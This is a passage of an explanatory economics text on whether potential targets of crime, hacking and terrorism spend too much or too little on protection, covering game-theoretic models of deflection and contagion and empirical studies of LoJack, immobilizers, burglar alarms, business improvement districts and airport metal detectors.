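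Lee proves that, for any number of targets, attacks are also rarer when the targets compete. A target that expects to be the weakest can make the attacking group's best option less attractive by paying for its own protection alone. Targets that act together have to protect every target to get the same result, because the group would strike whichever one they left weak. Safety therefore costs them more, so they buy less of it. In the example, an attack has a 51 percent chance of success at the lowest level of protection a competing target would choose, and a 56 percent chance at the level the two would choose together. Lee counts the extra safety as overinvestment because, as the table shows, competing targets spend 21.2 more than targets that decide together but reduce their expected loss by only 14.7.

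Even when the two targets decide together, they fall short of the collective optimum in the table's last row because of what Lee calls the commitment problem. Both would gain if the group expected strong protection and decided not to attack. But they spend the money after the group has made its decision, when protection can only make an attack less effective, so they go back to spending 7.1. The group foresees this, so a promise to spend 12.6 doesn't deter it.

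For the same reason, the targets in Lee's model can never eliminate attacks unless they can commit to spending on protection. If they were sure that no attack would come, they would spend nothing, and attacking would become worthwhile again. In the table, competing targets suffer fewer attacks than they would under the best joint plan. Sometimes, though, the best joint plan prevents attacks completely, and then competing targets suffer more.

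### A contract to share the losses

If a court could measure protection, the targets could sign a contract to spend the right amount and fine anyone who fell short. Lee doubts a court could, because protection includes effort as well as money. A contract could instead set payments between the targets that depend on whether an attack succeeds, fails, or never comes. It would work like mutual insurance, with the payments always adding up to zero.

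The simplest version of the contract splits the damage equally. In the two-target example, the spared target pays the victim 50 after a successful attack, so both lose 50 whichever one the group chose. Neither has any reason to push the attack onto the other, so the race stops. But a target that fails to stop an attack now bears only half the damage, so the contract only gets the pair to the table's second row, at a joint cost of 31.9.

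To reach 29.6, the contract must also reward a target for stopping an attack. In the example, the spared target would pay the other about 23 after any attack, successful or not. The attacked target then gains 23 if it stops the attack and loses 77 if it doesn't, so it has the full 100 at stake. On average it loses 23, the same amount the spared target pays, so again neither cares which of them the group picks. Lee proves that such a contract can reach the collective optimum whenever that optimum leaves some attacks, though the contract cannot prevent attacks completely.

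The reward depends on proving that a failed attack took place and whom it was aimed at. That is easy when guards stop a bomber at the gate, but if the police break up a plot during planning, there may be no proof of the intended target, or even that there was a plot. The contract then cannot pay for failed attacks, and the targets have to fall back on splitting the damage.

Lee expects this to be hardest between states. Uncovering plots early takes intelligence services and the legal power to use them, so governments do most of it, and this kind of protection is the hardest to verify. There is also no common authority that could make states join the contract or stay in it. A country that left and protected itself slightly better than the remaining members would avoid both the attack and the payments. Companies or cities within one country face the same temptation, but their government can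 make membership compulsory.

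## When do targets spend too little instead?

In the races described so far, the attacker can see how well each target is protected, an attack harms only the target it hits, and no target cares what happens to the others. If any of these conditions changes, protecting one target can make the others safer. A target that decides alone ignores this benefit, just as it ignores the harm from deflection, so it may buy too little protection.

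### Protection that the attacker cannot see

Because a burglar can't see a safe from the street, buying one doesn't deflect him. In Shavell's model, a household that buys hidden protection therefore treats its chance of a break-in, p, as fixed. It adds protection until the last dollar saves exactly a dollar:

−p·s'(x) = 1

As before, s(x) is what a thief takes from a household that spends x, and the left-hand side is the loss reduction effect. Households deciding together would also count the deterrence effect, −p'(x)s(x), because safes in every house make burglary less profitable. This works even if thieves don't know which houses have safes, as long as they learn from experience that many do.

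Households deciding alone buy less hidden protection than the collective optimum (Shavell's Proposition 2a) because they ignore its deterrent effect. Hidden protection does not deflect attacks to other targets, so deflection does not push their spending up.

Suppose a thief takes $1,000 from any house he breaks into, and each house has a 5 percent chance of a break-in each year. A safe costs $20 a year and cuts the haul to $700. If only one household bought a safe, it would reduce its expected loss by 5 percent of $300, or $15, which is less than the safe costs, so no household buys one. If safes in every house reduced the chance of a break-in to 3 percent, each household's expected loss would fall from $50 to $21, and each would be $9 better off after paying for the safe. But an agreement to buy safes would be hard to keep. With break-ins rarer, each safe would reduce its owner's expected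 loss by only 3 percent of $300, or $9 a year, so each household would want to get rid of its own and save the $20.

A window sticker announcing the safe could solve this problem. If thieves believed the sticker and a lone buyer's chance of a break-in fell to 1 percent, buying a safe would save $43, and every household would buy one. That is the best joint outcome if safes do discourage burglary. But if thieves kept breaking into 5 percent of houses whatever the households did, the stickers would lead each household to pay $20 for a safe that saved it $15. Making protection visible can therefore lead households that were spending too little to spend too much.

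Without the sticker, households facing such determined thieves would spend the right amount on protection. The only benefit of a hidden safe would be a smaller loss to theft, which its owner takes fully into account. Targets spend too little on hidden protection only when some attackers would give up if they learned that it was common.

Van Ypersele and Hotte think that visible protection always harms other potential victims, but they agree that hidden protection helps them. In their model, a fall in the payoff from crime hurts a victim when protection is visible but benefits her when it is hidden. This is probably because criminals who cannot see protection cannot single her out as the easier target, so she gains from the general fall in crime. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) estimated how much LoJack, a hidden system for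 recovering stolen cars, helped other car owners.

### Damage that spreads from one target to another

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. The bag that held it had been checked in with another airline and then transferred to Pan Am. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) use this spread of risk from one company to another to explain why companies may neglect security even when it is worth its cost to them as a group.

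In their example, two airlines each decide whether to screen their own passengers' checked bags. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of those bags. It also has a 20 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline, which would lose 1,000 as well. Screening costs 95 and finds every bomb in an airline's own bags but doesn't cover transferred bags. A second bomb on the same airline would add nothing to the loss. The table gives the expected cost to each airline, with airline 1 first.

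| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | 95, 95 | 295, 100 |
| **Airline 1 does not screen** | 100, 295 | 280, 280 |

If airline 2 screens, airline 1 pays 95 with screening and 100 without it, so it should screen too. If airline 2 doesn't screen, airline 1 pays 295 with screening and 280 without it, so it shouldn't screen either. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does, and the second costs them almost three times as much.

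Screening is worth less to airline 1 when its partner, airline 2, doesn't screen, because a bomb from airline 2 could still destroy the plane. The chance of this is one in five, so the value to airline 1 of screening its own bags falls by a fifth, from 100 to 80.

These two values determine what happens at other prices. If screening costs less than 80, both airlines buy it, whatever each expects the other to do. Between 80 and 100, either both screen or neither does. Between 100 and 280, neither screens, although both would be better off if they both did. Above 280, neither screens, and both would be worse off if they both did.

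At a price of 95, a tax of slightly more than 15 on any airline that doesn't screen would get rid of the bad equilibrium. Both airlines would then screen, so neither would pay the tax. An airline association could have a similar effect if its members refused transferred bags from airlines that don't screen.

The problem is much worse in computer networks because a hacker who gets into one computer can often reach all the others, while a bomb in a bag can destroy only one plane. Suppose there are ten airlines with the same risks as before, and each unscreened bomb that is transferred is equally likely to go to any of the other nine. An airline would still pay up to about 82 for screening even if nobody else screened. With ten computers, each of which has a 20 percent chance of infecting all the rest, an owner would pay only up to about 13 for protection if nobody else had any. With fifty computers,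 the owner would pay close to zero.

Kunreuther and Heal contrast airline screening with burglar alarms. An announced alarm fully protects its owner, whatever the neighbours do. In both cases, a target has more reason to buy protection when others have bought it. But an alarm makes the neighbouring house less safe, whereas screening by one airline makes its partner safer.

In their airline model, the bomber doesn't look for the airline with the weakest security. An unscreened airline has the same 10 percent chance of a bomb in its own bags whether or not the other airline screens. The model therefore includes contagion but not deflection.

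### Contagion when the attacker chooses where to start

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) studies both together. An attacker infects one member of a network, say one of several companies with connected computers. The infection spreads along every connection until it reaches an immune company. Each company i buys a probability qᵢ of being immune, and each increase in that probability costs more than the last.

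When the attack strikes at random, the risk to any company splits into two parts:

chance that i catches the infection = (1 − qᵢ) × chance that the infection reaches i

The company's own protection affects only the first part. The second depends on where it sits in the network and on the protection that everybody else has bought. For another company j, that second part splits again:

chance that the infection reaches j = chance that it gets there without i + (1 − qᵢ) × Qⱼᵢ

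Here Qⱼᵢ is the chance that the infection can reach j only by passing through i, if i is not immune. The last term is the externality, and it shrinks as i buys more protection. When i decides alone, it buys protection until the cost of a little more equals the chance that the infection reaches it. A joint plan would also count the reduction in risk at every other company. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that companies therefore spend too little if they are all in equivalent positions and make the same choice.

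With the protection costs that Acemoglu and colleagues use in one of their examples, two connected companies that face a random attack and decide separately would each choose a 59 percent chance of immunity. The best joint choice is 63 percent, which would lower each company's risk of infection from 29 percent to 25 percent.

The result reverses when the attacker looks at both companies before he strikes. He wants the infection to spread, so he prefers to start at a company that is unlikely to stop it. Extra protection then both blocks an infection that arrives and makes the attacker more likely to start elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues report that each company then chooses a 66 percent chance of immunity, above the joint optimum of 63 percent. Each company's protection still shields the other from contagion, but the incentive to deflect the attack outweighs this effect.

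Each mistake adds little to a company's total cost in this example. Counting infections and protection, that cost is about 1 percent above the minimum at 59 percent immunity and less than half a percent above it at 66 percent. The two externalities partly cancel out, so connected targets may waste less on a race than unconnected ones.

Which externality is stronger depends on how easily the attacker can aim. In the model, concentrating on one company takes him more effort than spreading his chances evenly, because precise targeting requires detailed knowledge of everyone's security. If aiming is hard enough, he strikes almost at random and the companies spend too little again, but if it is easy, they can spend too much. If aiming takes no effort, the companies may have no stable level of protection, as in the races against an attacker who always picks the weakest target.

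Other models also suggest that contagion alone doesn't prevent a race. In the three-level example from Bachrach and colleagues, both defenders overspent even though a successful attack always spread. *Multi-Defender Security Games on Networks* (Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford, 2014) likewise found that separate defenders tend to overprotect their targets, even when each defender's protection helps the others a lot.

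### Too little in one place and too much in another

The airlines had more reason to screen when their partners did. In the network model with a random attack, however, companies need less protection when others buy more. This is because screening stops only a bomb that starts in the airline's own bags, whereas immunity stops an infection from any source. Companies can therefore rely on others to buy protection, and the wrong companies may end up buying it.

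Suppose a software supplier is connected to four customers, who aren't connected to each other. A random attack hits one of the five companies, and an infection costs each company it reaches 100. Full immunity costs 30. If all four customers buy it, the supplier can be infected only by a direct hit, which has a 20 percent chance. Its expected loss is 20, so it won't pay 30 for immunity. Without protection, each customer would face a 40 percent risk, half of it through the supplier. Its expected loss would be 40, so it has good reason to pay.

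This is an equilibrium. Its joint cost is 140, made up of 120 for protection and 20 in expected losses. The best plan is for only the supplier to buy protection, which costs 30 and leaves the four customers with expected losses of 20 each, for a total of 110. In the equilibrium, the supplier spends too little, and its customers spend too much to make up for it.

The better plan is also an equilibrium. If no customer has protection, the supplier is certain to catch the infection, so it would pay 30 to avoid losing 100. Once the supplier is immune, each customer's risk is too small to justify the expense. Which equilibrium the companies reach may depend on who moves first or on what each expects the others to do.

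Infections are rarer in the more expensive equilibrium, where an average of 0.2 companies are infected, compared with 0.8 under the best plan. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example with the same layout in which companies can also buy partial immunity. In that example, the averages are 0.16 in equilibrium and 0.64 under the best plan.

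The best spending for the group depends on how many others a company shields, but a company deciding alone considers how well others shield it. In the 2016 model, when protection is so expensive that every company buys only a little, they all spend too little. The shortfall is largest for the company that lies between the most others.

### Countries whose people live and travel abroad

Countries face a similar problem even without contagion, because an attack in one country can kill citizens of another. Sandler and Lapan modeled this in 1988 with two countries and one terrorist group. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain that each country's protection has mixed effects on the other. It may divert the attack to the other country, but it also protects that country's citizens when they visit and may dissuade the group from attacking anyone. The more fanatical the group,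 the less likely protection is to dissuade it.

Suppose the group will attack one of two similar countries, whatever the countries do. An attack causes damage of 100, which a security measure reduces to 80. If only one country adopts the measure, its chance of being attacked also falls from 50 to 30 percent.

If all the victims are residents, a country that adopts the measure alone cuts its expected loss from 50 to 24. The other country's expected loss rises from 50 to 70, and it can reduce this to 40 by adopting the measure too. If the measure costs 12, both countries therefore buy it, and each ends up with a total cost of 52, compared with 50 if neither had bought it.

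Now suppose that half the victims of an attack in either country would be citizens of the other, such as tourists, diplomats and employees of foreign companies. Each country then bears half the damage wherever the attack occurs, so neither gains by deflecting an attack to the other. A country that adopts the measure alone reduces the expected damage across both countries from 100 to 94, but its own citizens are spared only 3. If the other country has already adopted it, they are spared 7. At a price of 8, neither country buys the measure, even though each would avoid 10 in damage if both did.

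In *Global terrorism*, Sandler and Siqueira (2006) reach the same conclusion with a general model. Countries protect too much when attacks damage only interests at home, and too little when terrorism is globalised, meaning that their people and property are also at risk abroad. Most countries fall between these two cases. In the example, a country whose citizens would be a tenth of the victims abroad would still gain a lot by deflecting the attack.

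A country can also spend too little because the attackers mostly target foreigners. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) cites the Greek group 17 November, which attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets in Greece. The group carried out 146 attacks and killed 22 people before the police made their first arrests in 2002, after a bomb went off by accident. The case fits the theory, though weak incentives are not the only possible reason the police took so long.

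Sharing intelligence can lead countries to overspend even more on protection if they don't also agree on how much to spend. Sandler and Lapan showed that when targets learn more about whom the terrorists would prefer to attack, each can use the information to push the attack towards somebody else. But a tip that lets the police arrest the group would help every country.

*Games and Terrorism*, a survey of the field by Sandler and Siqueira (2008), points out that the terrorist group in the 1988 model is passive and only chooses the more vulnerable country. It doesn't plan ahead or build up its strength to overcome better defences.

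### Why countries prefer guards to going after the attacker

A country can also try to weaken the attacker, for example by arresting members of a terrorist group, freezing its money or destroying its camps. Success protects everyone the group might have attacked, but the country that acts bears the cost. Other countries therefore have a reason to wait for someone else to act.

Sandler compares attacking the group with hardening in two small games. In the first, a country that hardens gains 6 but makes each country, itself included, lose 4. Its own loss comes from the spending and the risk to its citizens abroad, and the other country's loss comes from deflected attacks. In the second, a country that attacks the group loses 6 but makes each country gain 4. The table shows the net result.

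| | Both countries do it | Only one does it | Neither does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardening** | −2 each | 2 for that country, −4 for the other | 0 each |
| **Action against the group** | 2 each | −2 for that country, 4 for the other | 0 each |

Hardening leaves a country 2 better off than doing nothing, whatever the other does, while acting against the group leaves it 2 worse off. Both countries therefore harden and neither acts. Each ends up with −2, but would have had 2 if both had acted. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, find the same bias when governments can choose either policy or both. Defence mostly benefits the country that pays for it, whereas action against terrorists benefits every potential target.

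The bias can disappear if the terrorists attack one country much more often than the rest. Sandler and Arce give the example of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If acting against the group brings the United States a benefit of 8 instead of 4, it gains 2 by acting alone. The European Union still does better by staying out, since it receives a benefit of 4 without acting. There is still too little action, because if the EU joined in, it would lose 2 but the United States would gain another 4.

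Different payoffs can change the result. If doing nothing would be a disaster, one country will act even though the other contributes nothing. If success requires both countries to act, each will act only if it expects the other to. Sandler and Siqueira therefore say only that countries usually do too little against the attackers.

Sandler and Siqueira find that having one country move first tends to reduce the inefficiency in hardening but increase it in action against terrorists. In their model, neither policy ever reaches the right level. The likely reason for the difference is how the second country responds. If the leader buys more protection, the follower does too, which pushes the attack back toward the leader, so a leader that foresees this has less reason to add protection. If the leader does more against the terrorist group, the follower does less. The leader can therefore hold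 back and leave part of the work to the follower, which doesn't make up all the difference.

### Which way the error goes

The table gives the prediction for each condition separately. When several conditions apply at once, whether targets spend too much or too little depends on which externality is larger, as with the two connected companies.

| Condition | What a target deciding alone gets wrong | Predicted spending |
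|---|---|---|
| Visible protection; attackers respond more to differences between targets than to the general level of protection | Ignores the harm from deflection | Too much |
| Visible protection; attackers respond more to the general level | Ignores most of the deterrence | Too little |
| Hidden protection; some attackers would give up if it were common | Ignores deterrence | Too little |
| Hidden protection; number of attacks fixed | Nothing | About right |
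| Contagion; random attack; targets in equivalent positions | Ignores the protection it gives others | Too little |
| Contagion; attacker sees protection and can aim cheaply | Ignores both the harm from deflection and the protection it gives others | Often too much |
| Contagion; random attack; some targets much better connected than others | Relies on others, or makes up for their neglect | Can be too little at central targets and too much elsewhere |
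| Countries with only residents at risk | Ignores attacks deflected abroad | Too much |
| Countries with many citizens and much property at risk abroad | Ignores the protection it gives foreigners | Too little |
| Action against the attacker himself | Ignores the benefit to other targets | Usually too little |

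## Does protecting homes and cars move crime to the neighbours?

Car theft offers a good test of these predictions because thieves in Mexico could learn from advertisements which cars had a LoJack, while thieves in American cities couldn't tell. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the operators switch it on remotely and follow the signal.

### A hidden tracker in American cities

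LoJack came to Massachusetts in 1986 and to eleven more American markets by the end of 1994. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt used its arrival to estimate its effect on car theft. Their data covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to lecture slides titled *Lojack*. The company allowed no sticker or other sign that a car had the device, so any fall in thefts benefited drivers in general.

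*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of a study it issued, reports one fewer car theft a year for every three Lojack devices installed in central cities. Car thefts also fell elsewhere in the same states, though by less, and other crimes hardly changed. If thieves had moved to the suburbs or taken up burglary instead, those numbers should have risen.

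Five years after LoJack arrived in a city, only about 2 percent of cars there had it. But even a small share is dangerous for a professional thief. If 3 percent of cars have the device and a thief steals 100 cars a year, the chance that none of them has it is 0.97 to the power 100, or about 5 percent. The signal can also lead the police to the workshop where his customers strip the cars for parts. Police used LoJack to break up 53 of these workshops in Los Angeles alone.

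The main weakness is that LoJack did not arrive in cities at random. According to the slides, cities with LoJack averaged 18 car thefts per 1,000 people, against 12 in all the cities studied. Boston's car theft rate fell by half after LoJack arrived, but crime was changing quickly in those years, so some of that fall may have had other causes. Ayres and Levitt collected data on policing, the local economy and the age of the population to allow for this, but that helps only with the causes they could measure.

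### The same tracker, advertised, in Mexico

From 2001, Ford fitted LoJack free of charge in certain new models sold in Jalisco and later in three more Mexican states. Its dealers advertised this, so a thief could recognize a protected car by its model and location. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) covers thefts of insured cars from 1999 to 2004. The table shows its estimates of the change in thefts for four groups of cars. The true change probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

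| Group of cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models, LoJack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| LoJack models, other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models, LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Cars protected by LoJack became 48 percent less likely to be stolen. The same models became 52 percent more likely to be stolen in states without LoJack, and these extra thefts equalled 18 percent of the reduction in thefts of protected cars. The risk to those models rose by 156 percent in the nearest states, those within about 320 kilometres. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change farther away. He thinks thieves were stealing cars for their parts, which would explain why they crossed a state border to find the same model when other models were parked nearby.

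Gonzalez-Navarro compared thefts in each group with earlier thefts in the same group, allowing for trends in each state. He avoided the more usual comparison with unprotected cars because thefts might have moved to those cars. However, his estimates of LoJack's effect would also include the effect of anything else that changed thefts of the same models at the same time. As a check, he assumed that the most distant states were unaffected and used them for comparison. The estimated shift to other states stayed the same, and the estimated fall in thefts of protected cars was slightly smaller.

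The two studies support the theory that hidden protection helps the neighbours and visible protection can harm them. But the studies also differed in which cars had LoJack. In the American cities a few cars of every kind had it, while in Mexico every new car of certain models did.

### Immobilizers and the older cars without them

An electronic immobilizer stops a car's engine from running without the right key, so a thief cannot start it by joining the ignition wires. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with the device rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

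In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) studied Dutch thefts of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers made immobilizers standard in different models in different years, which let them separate the device's effect from those of a car's age and year of manufacture. They report that theft risk was 72 percent lower for cars with immobilizers than for those without. Part of that gap arose because thieves turned to older cars without immobilizers, whose risk rose by 26 percent. Van Ours and Vollaard subtract this rise from the 72 percent to get a net reduction of 46 percent. A later version, *The engine immobiliser*, puts the net reduction at 40 percent. The 26 percent estimate is imprecise, and the true rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50 percent.

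The net figure is the change in theft risk for a car with an immobilizer, compared with the time before any car of its model had one. The change in total thefts also depends on how many cars are still unprotected. The percentages are taken directly from a logarithmic scale, and converting them exactly gives a fall of about 37 percent for a protected car and a rise of about 30 percent for an unprotected one. If half of all cars had the device and the risks were otherwise equal, total thefts would fall by only about 4 percent. They would fall by about 20 percent if three-quarters of cars had it, and by 37 percent if all did. These totals are rough, because the rise for unprotected cars may change as they become scarcer.

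Russell Webster's summary of a report by Morgan, Shaw, Feist and Byron describes a comparison of countries that adopted immobilizers at different speeds. At first the devices had little effect on car crime because thieves switched to older cars, but theft dropped sharply once most cars had them. Britain's steering-column locks had also sent thieves to older cars. Germany had required the locks in every car in 1961, including those already on the road, and Cook and MacDonald report a sharp drop in theft there.

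In the United States, vehicle theft fell by 80 percent between 1990 and 2020. Farrell found in *The Great American Car Crime Decline* that theft of cars with immobilizers fell by 80 percent relative to a matched group of other cars. Thefts of new, secure cars began to fall first, but thefts of older cars later fell too, which suggests that thieves did not permanently switch to older cars when immobilizers made new ones harder to steal.

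A thief can't see an immobilizer but can often guess whether a car has one. Dutch number plates, for example, show roughly when a car was made. Cars built just before their model got immobilizers had lower theft rates than those built a few years earlier. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that thieves may have avoided these cars because they looked like protected ones.

The immobilizer also worked best for the cars at least risk of theft. It reduced thefts by an estimated 70 percent or so in the two cheapest classes of car, compared with 16 percent for executive cars, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Joyriders probably gave up more easily than professionals, who could steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. About ten years after immobilizers were introduced, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

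### Alarms on houses

Visible burglar alarms should deflect crime much as the advertised tracker did, but the evidence on them is far weaker. Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that alarms by themselves reduce burglary.

Collett-Schmitt had no count of alarms for each American county, so she used sales of security services as a stand-in. Burglary was only slightly lower where alarms seemed more common. Perhaps alarms do little, or they protect their owners well but send most of the burglars to the neighbours.

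To tell these apart, Collett-Schmitt looked at the discounts that 38 insurers in Illinois gave to customers with alarms. An insurer saves money when burglars avoid those customers, but it pays more claims if the burglars go to its other customers. A company that insures more of the neighbours should therefore offer a smaller discount. She found this pattern on average but could not establish it for any single company. She also built a model of the insurance market to estimate how often burglars would enter unprotected homes if nobody had an alarm. For some types of house and alarm, the harm to homes without alarms may have outweighed the protection of homes with them. Both methods work only if insurers know about deflection and account for it in their prices. Collett-Schmitt still thinks alarms probably do more good than harm.

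Comparing burglary rates in houses with and without alarms doesn't by itself show whether alarms prevent burglaries or move them to other houses. Collett-Schmitt cites a survey by Buck and Hakim of homeowners near Philadelphia who had taken at least three minor precautions. Among these, homes without alarms were 5.2 times as likely to be burgled as homes with them. Suppose that burglars enter 10 of 100 houses with alarms and 52 of 100 houses without, which gives the same ratio. If no house had an alarm, there might have been 52 burglaries in each group, in which case the alarms prevented 42. But there might instead have been 31 in each, in which case the alarms only moved 21 burglaries from one group to the other.

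### Guards for a whole district

Unlike households that buy alarms individually, property owners who pay for guards together have to consider one another. In Los Angeles, they can form a business improvement district, a non-profit organization that provides services such as security patrols and street cleaning. The district can tax every owner in its area, including those who didn't ask for the district.

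Cook and MacDonald, in *Public Safety Through Private Action*, studied 30 of these districts using police data on 1,072 neighbourhoods from 1994 to 2005. The districts started in different years, so Cook and MacDonald could compare crime before and after each one began while allowing for trends in the surrounding police division. Serious crime fell by about 28 incidents a year per neighbourhood, or 11 percent, and robbery fell by 18 percent. Arrests also fell, by about a third, so the drop in crime did not come from more arrests.

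Cook and MacDonald found no sign that crime rose or fell in the areas next to the districts. *The Privatization of Public Safety in Urban Neighborhoods* cites an earlier study by Hoyt that found little displacement from similar districts in Philadelphia.

But owners choose whether to form a district, and may do so when a neighbourhood is already changing. Cook and MacDonald therefore also allowed for crime in the two years before and after each district started, and their results stayed much the same. The guards' share of the fall is harder to determine, because many districts also removed rubbish and graffiti and some installed cameras. Still, districts that spent more on security had larger falls in robbery, assault and burglary, though not in car theft.

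### Why most reviews find little displacement

The Los Angeles result is typical of research on protecting places. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 574 observations from 102 evaluations and found displacement about as often as diffusion of benefits. Cook and MacDonald report that when crime did move, it usually rose less elsewhere than it fell at the protected place. They also cite research by Draca, Machin and Witt on London, where the police put more officers on the streets of certain boroughs after terrorist attacks. Crime fell in those boroughs, with no evidence that it moved elsewhere. Cook and MacDonald call this result typical of studies of concentrated policing in high-crime places.

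Van Ours and Vollaard expect displacement to be limited because offenders tend to use methods and opportunities they know. A thief who has learned to hot-wire cars needs time and effort to learn something else. The Mexican car thieves, however, had a strong motive to keep looking, because their buyers apparently wanted parts for particular models.

The reviews provide limited evidence about private protection. Counting how often displacement occurred gives a slight shift the same weight as a large one. Many of the studies also concern police patrols, which may catch an offender before he goes elsewhere, whereas a visible lock mostly encourages him to choose another target.

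### Crime that moves where nobody looks

Deflected crime can be hard to detect when it spreads over many targets. If all 119 thefts that LoJack prevented in Mexico had moved to other models in the same states, thefts of those models would have risen by only 3 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro's best estimate is that thefts of those models fell, but his margin of error includes a rise of about 160 thefts a year. The true share of thefts that moved could therefore be well above 18 percent.

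Crime can also move beyond the area that researchers check. In the Los Angeles study, researchers looked for displaced crime in adjacent neighbourhoods. In Mexico, thieves moved to other states, so researchers would have missed them by checking only the surrounding streets.

If crime moves to the places that researchers use for comparison, protection looks more effective than it is. Suppose two districts have 100 crimes each. Guards in one push 10 crimes into the other, so the first has 90 and the second 110. A researcher who uses the second district to estimate what would have happened without guards will conclude that the guards prevented 20 crimes, when they prevented none.

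Offenders may also turn to other crimes. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change in convictions for kidnapping or drug offences in the Mexican states with LoJack. Theft convictions rose by about 10 percent, though this could be chance. The records combine all kinds of theft, so the rise could mean that the police caught more car thieves or that car thieves had started stealing other things. In the Netherlands, van Ours and Vollaard found that motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995. Thieves could also get round the immobilizer by stealing keys from houses, but anecdotal evidence suggests that only a minority adopted methods of this kind.

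### Do the owners spend too much?

Most of this research measures where crime goes, and much less of it compares the cost of protection with its benefits to everyone. Researchers who have made that comparison have mostly found that owners spend too little on protection.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, one more LoJack benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit, so drivers bought far fewer than would have been best for them as a group, as predicted for hidden protection.

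Gonzalez-Navarro did not compare costs and benefits, but his estimates indicate roughly how much deflection distorts the incentive to buy visible protection. Owners of protected cars avoided 119 thefts a year, but thefts of those models fell by only 97 overall because some moved to unprotected cars. Owners who counted only their own gain would therefore value LoJack about 23 percent too highly. They might still have bought too little protection, since insurance covers much of the loss from theft. Ford had hoped that the free trackers would attract customers, but its market share did not rise, and it cancelled the programme in 2006.

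The immobilizer cost about 50 euros per car. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that preventing one theft cost about 1,500 euros, while a typical vehicle theft does about 6,600 euros of harm to society. On their assumptions, the requirement pays for itself if it reduces thefts by more than about 10 percent, so it can be worthwhile even if many thefts move to older cars. Yet drivers and manufacturers were slow to adopt the device when the law did not require it. Twenty years after it came on the market, about a third of American cars had one, compared with almost 90 percent of Dutch cars. Van Ours and Vollaard think people neglect protection against rare events. Their study is therefore evidence of deflection without overinvestment. It cannot show what happens when owners try to outdo one another's protection, because the law gave every new car the same device.

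Cook and MacDonald estimate that an extra $10,000 of security spending by a business improvement district in Los Angeles brought more than $200,000 in benefits. At that rate, the spending would be worthwhile unless about 19 of every 20 prevented crimes reappeared elsewhere, so even owners acting together seem to have bought too little security.

Overinvestment is more plausible for burglar alarms, which are visible and bought by individual households. Buck and Hakim put the annual cost of alarms in Tredyffrin, a township near Philadelphia, at $1.07 million and the benefits at $1.55 million, according to Collett-Schmitt. If the benefits include burglaries that moved to other houses, alarms would cost the community more than they saved once those burglaries made up about 31 percent of the benefits. Collett-Schmitt's research suggests that some burglaries do move, but it doesn't establish whether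 the share in Tredyffrin was above that level.

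## Do terrorists and hackers move to softer targets?

On 5 January 1973 American airports began to screen passengers with metal detectors, and airports in other countries soon did the same. Aircraft hijackings had averaged more than 16 a quarter worldwide. According to Sandler, they immediately fell by almost 11 a quarter.

Metal detectors at airports made it harder to carry a gun onto a plane, but terrorists could still take hostages elsewhere. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They found that the detectors reduced skyjackings but increased assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Sandler reports 14 fewer skyjackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds and 7 more assassinations.

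The two increases add up to more than the fall, but threats and incidents involving diplomats also fell, so the total may not have risen. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes the result as one-for-one substitution that left the number of terrorist incidents unchanged.

In their overview of the field, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) see the same shift in the yearly counts for the three years after January 1973. They attribute it to the attackers' goals. Skyjackings and kidnappings can both bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity, so attackers can substitute one for the other.

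### How the estimate works

Enders and Sandler combined two statistical methods. A vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each kind from recent numbers of every kind, so that a busy quarter for kidnappings can affect the forecast for skyjackings. Intervention analysis adds a switch for each policy. In simplified form, the equation for skyjackings is

skyjackings this quarter = baseline + effect of recent attacks of all kinds + b·D

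where D is 0 before the detectors arrived and 1 afterwards. The number b is the jump that recent attacks cannot explain. A negative b for skyjackings together with a positive b for kidnappings suggests substitution.

The switch also captures the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, point out that the United States and Cuba agreed on 3 February 1973 to return hijackers or put them on trial. Two days later, the American aviation authority required police officers at every passenger checkpoint. The three measures came so close together that Dugan and colleagues had to treat them as one.

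Hijackings had also surged before 1973, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came faster after a run of successful ones. A measure that stopped a few hijackers could therefore also have prevented the hijackings that their success would have inspired. This would be the opposite of deflection, since a failed hijacking would make other aircraft safer.

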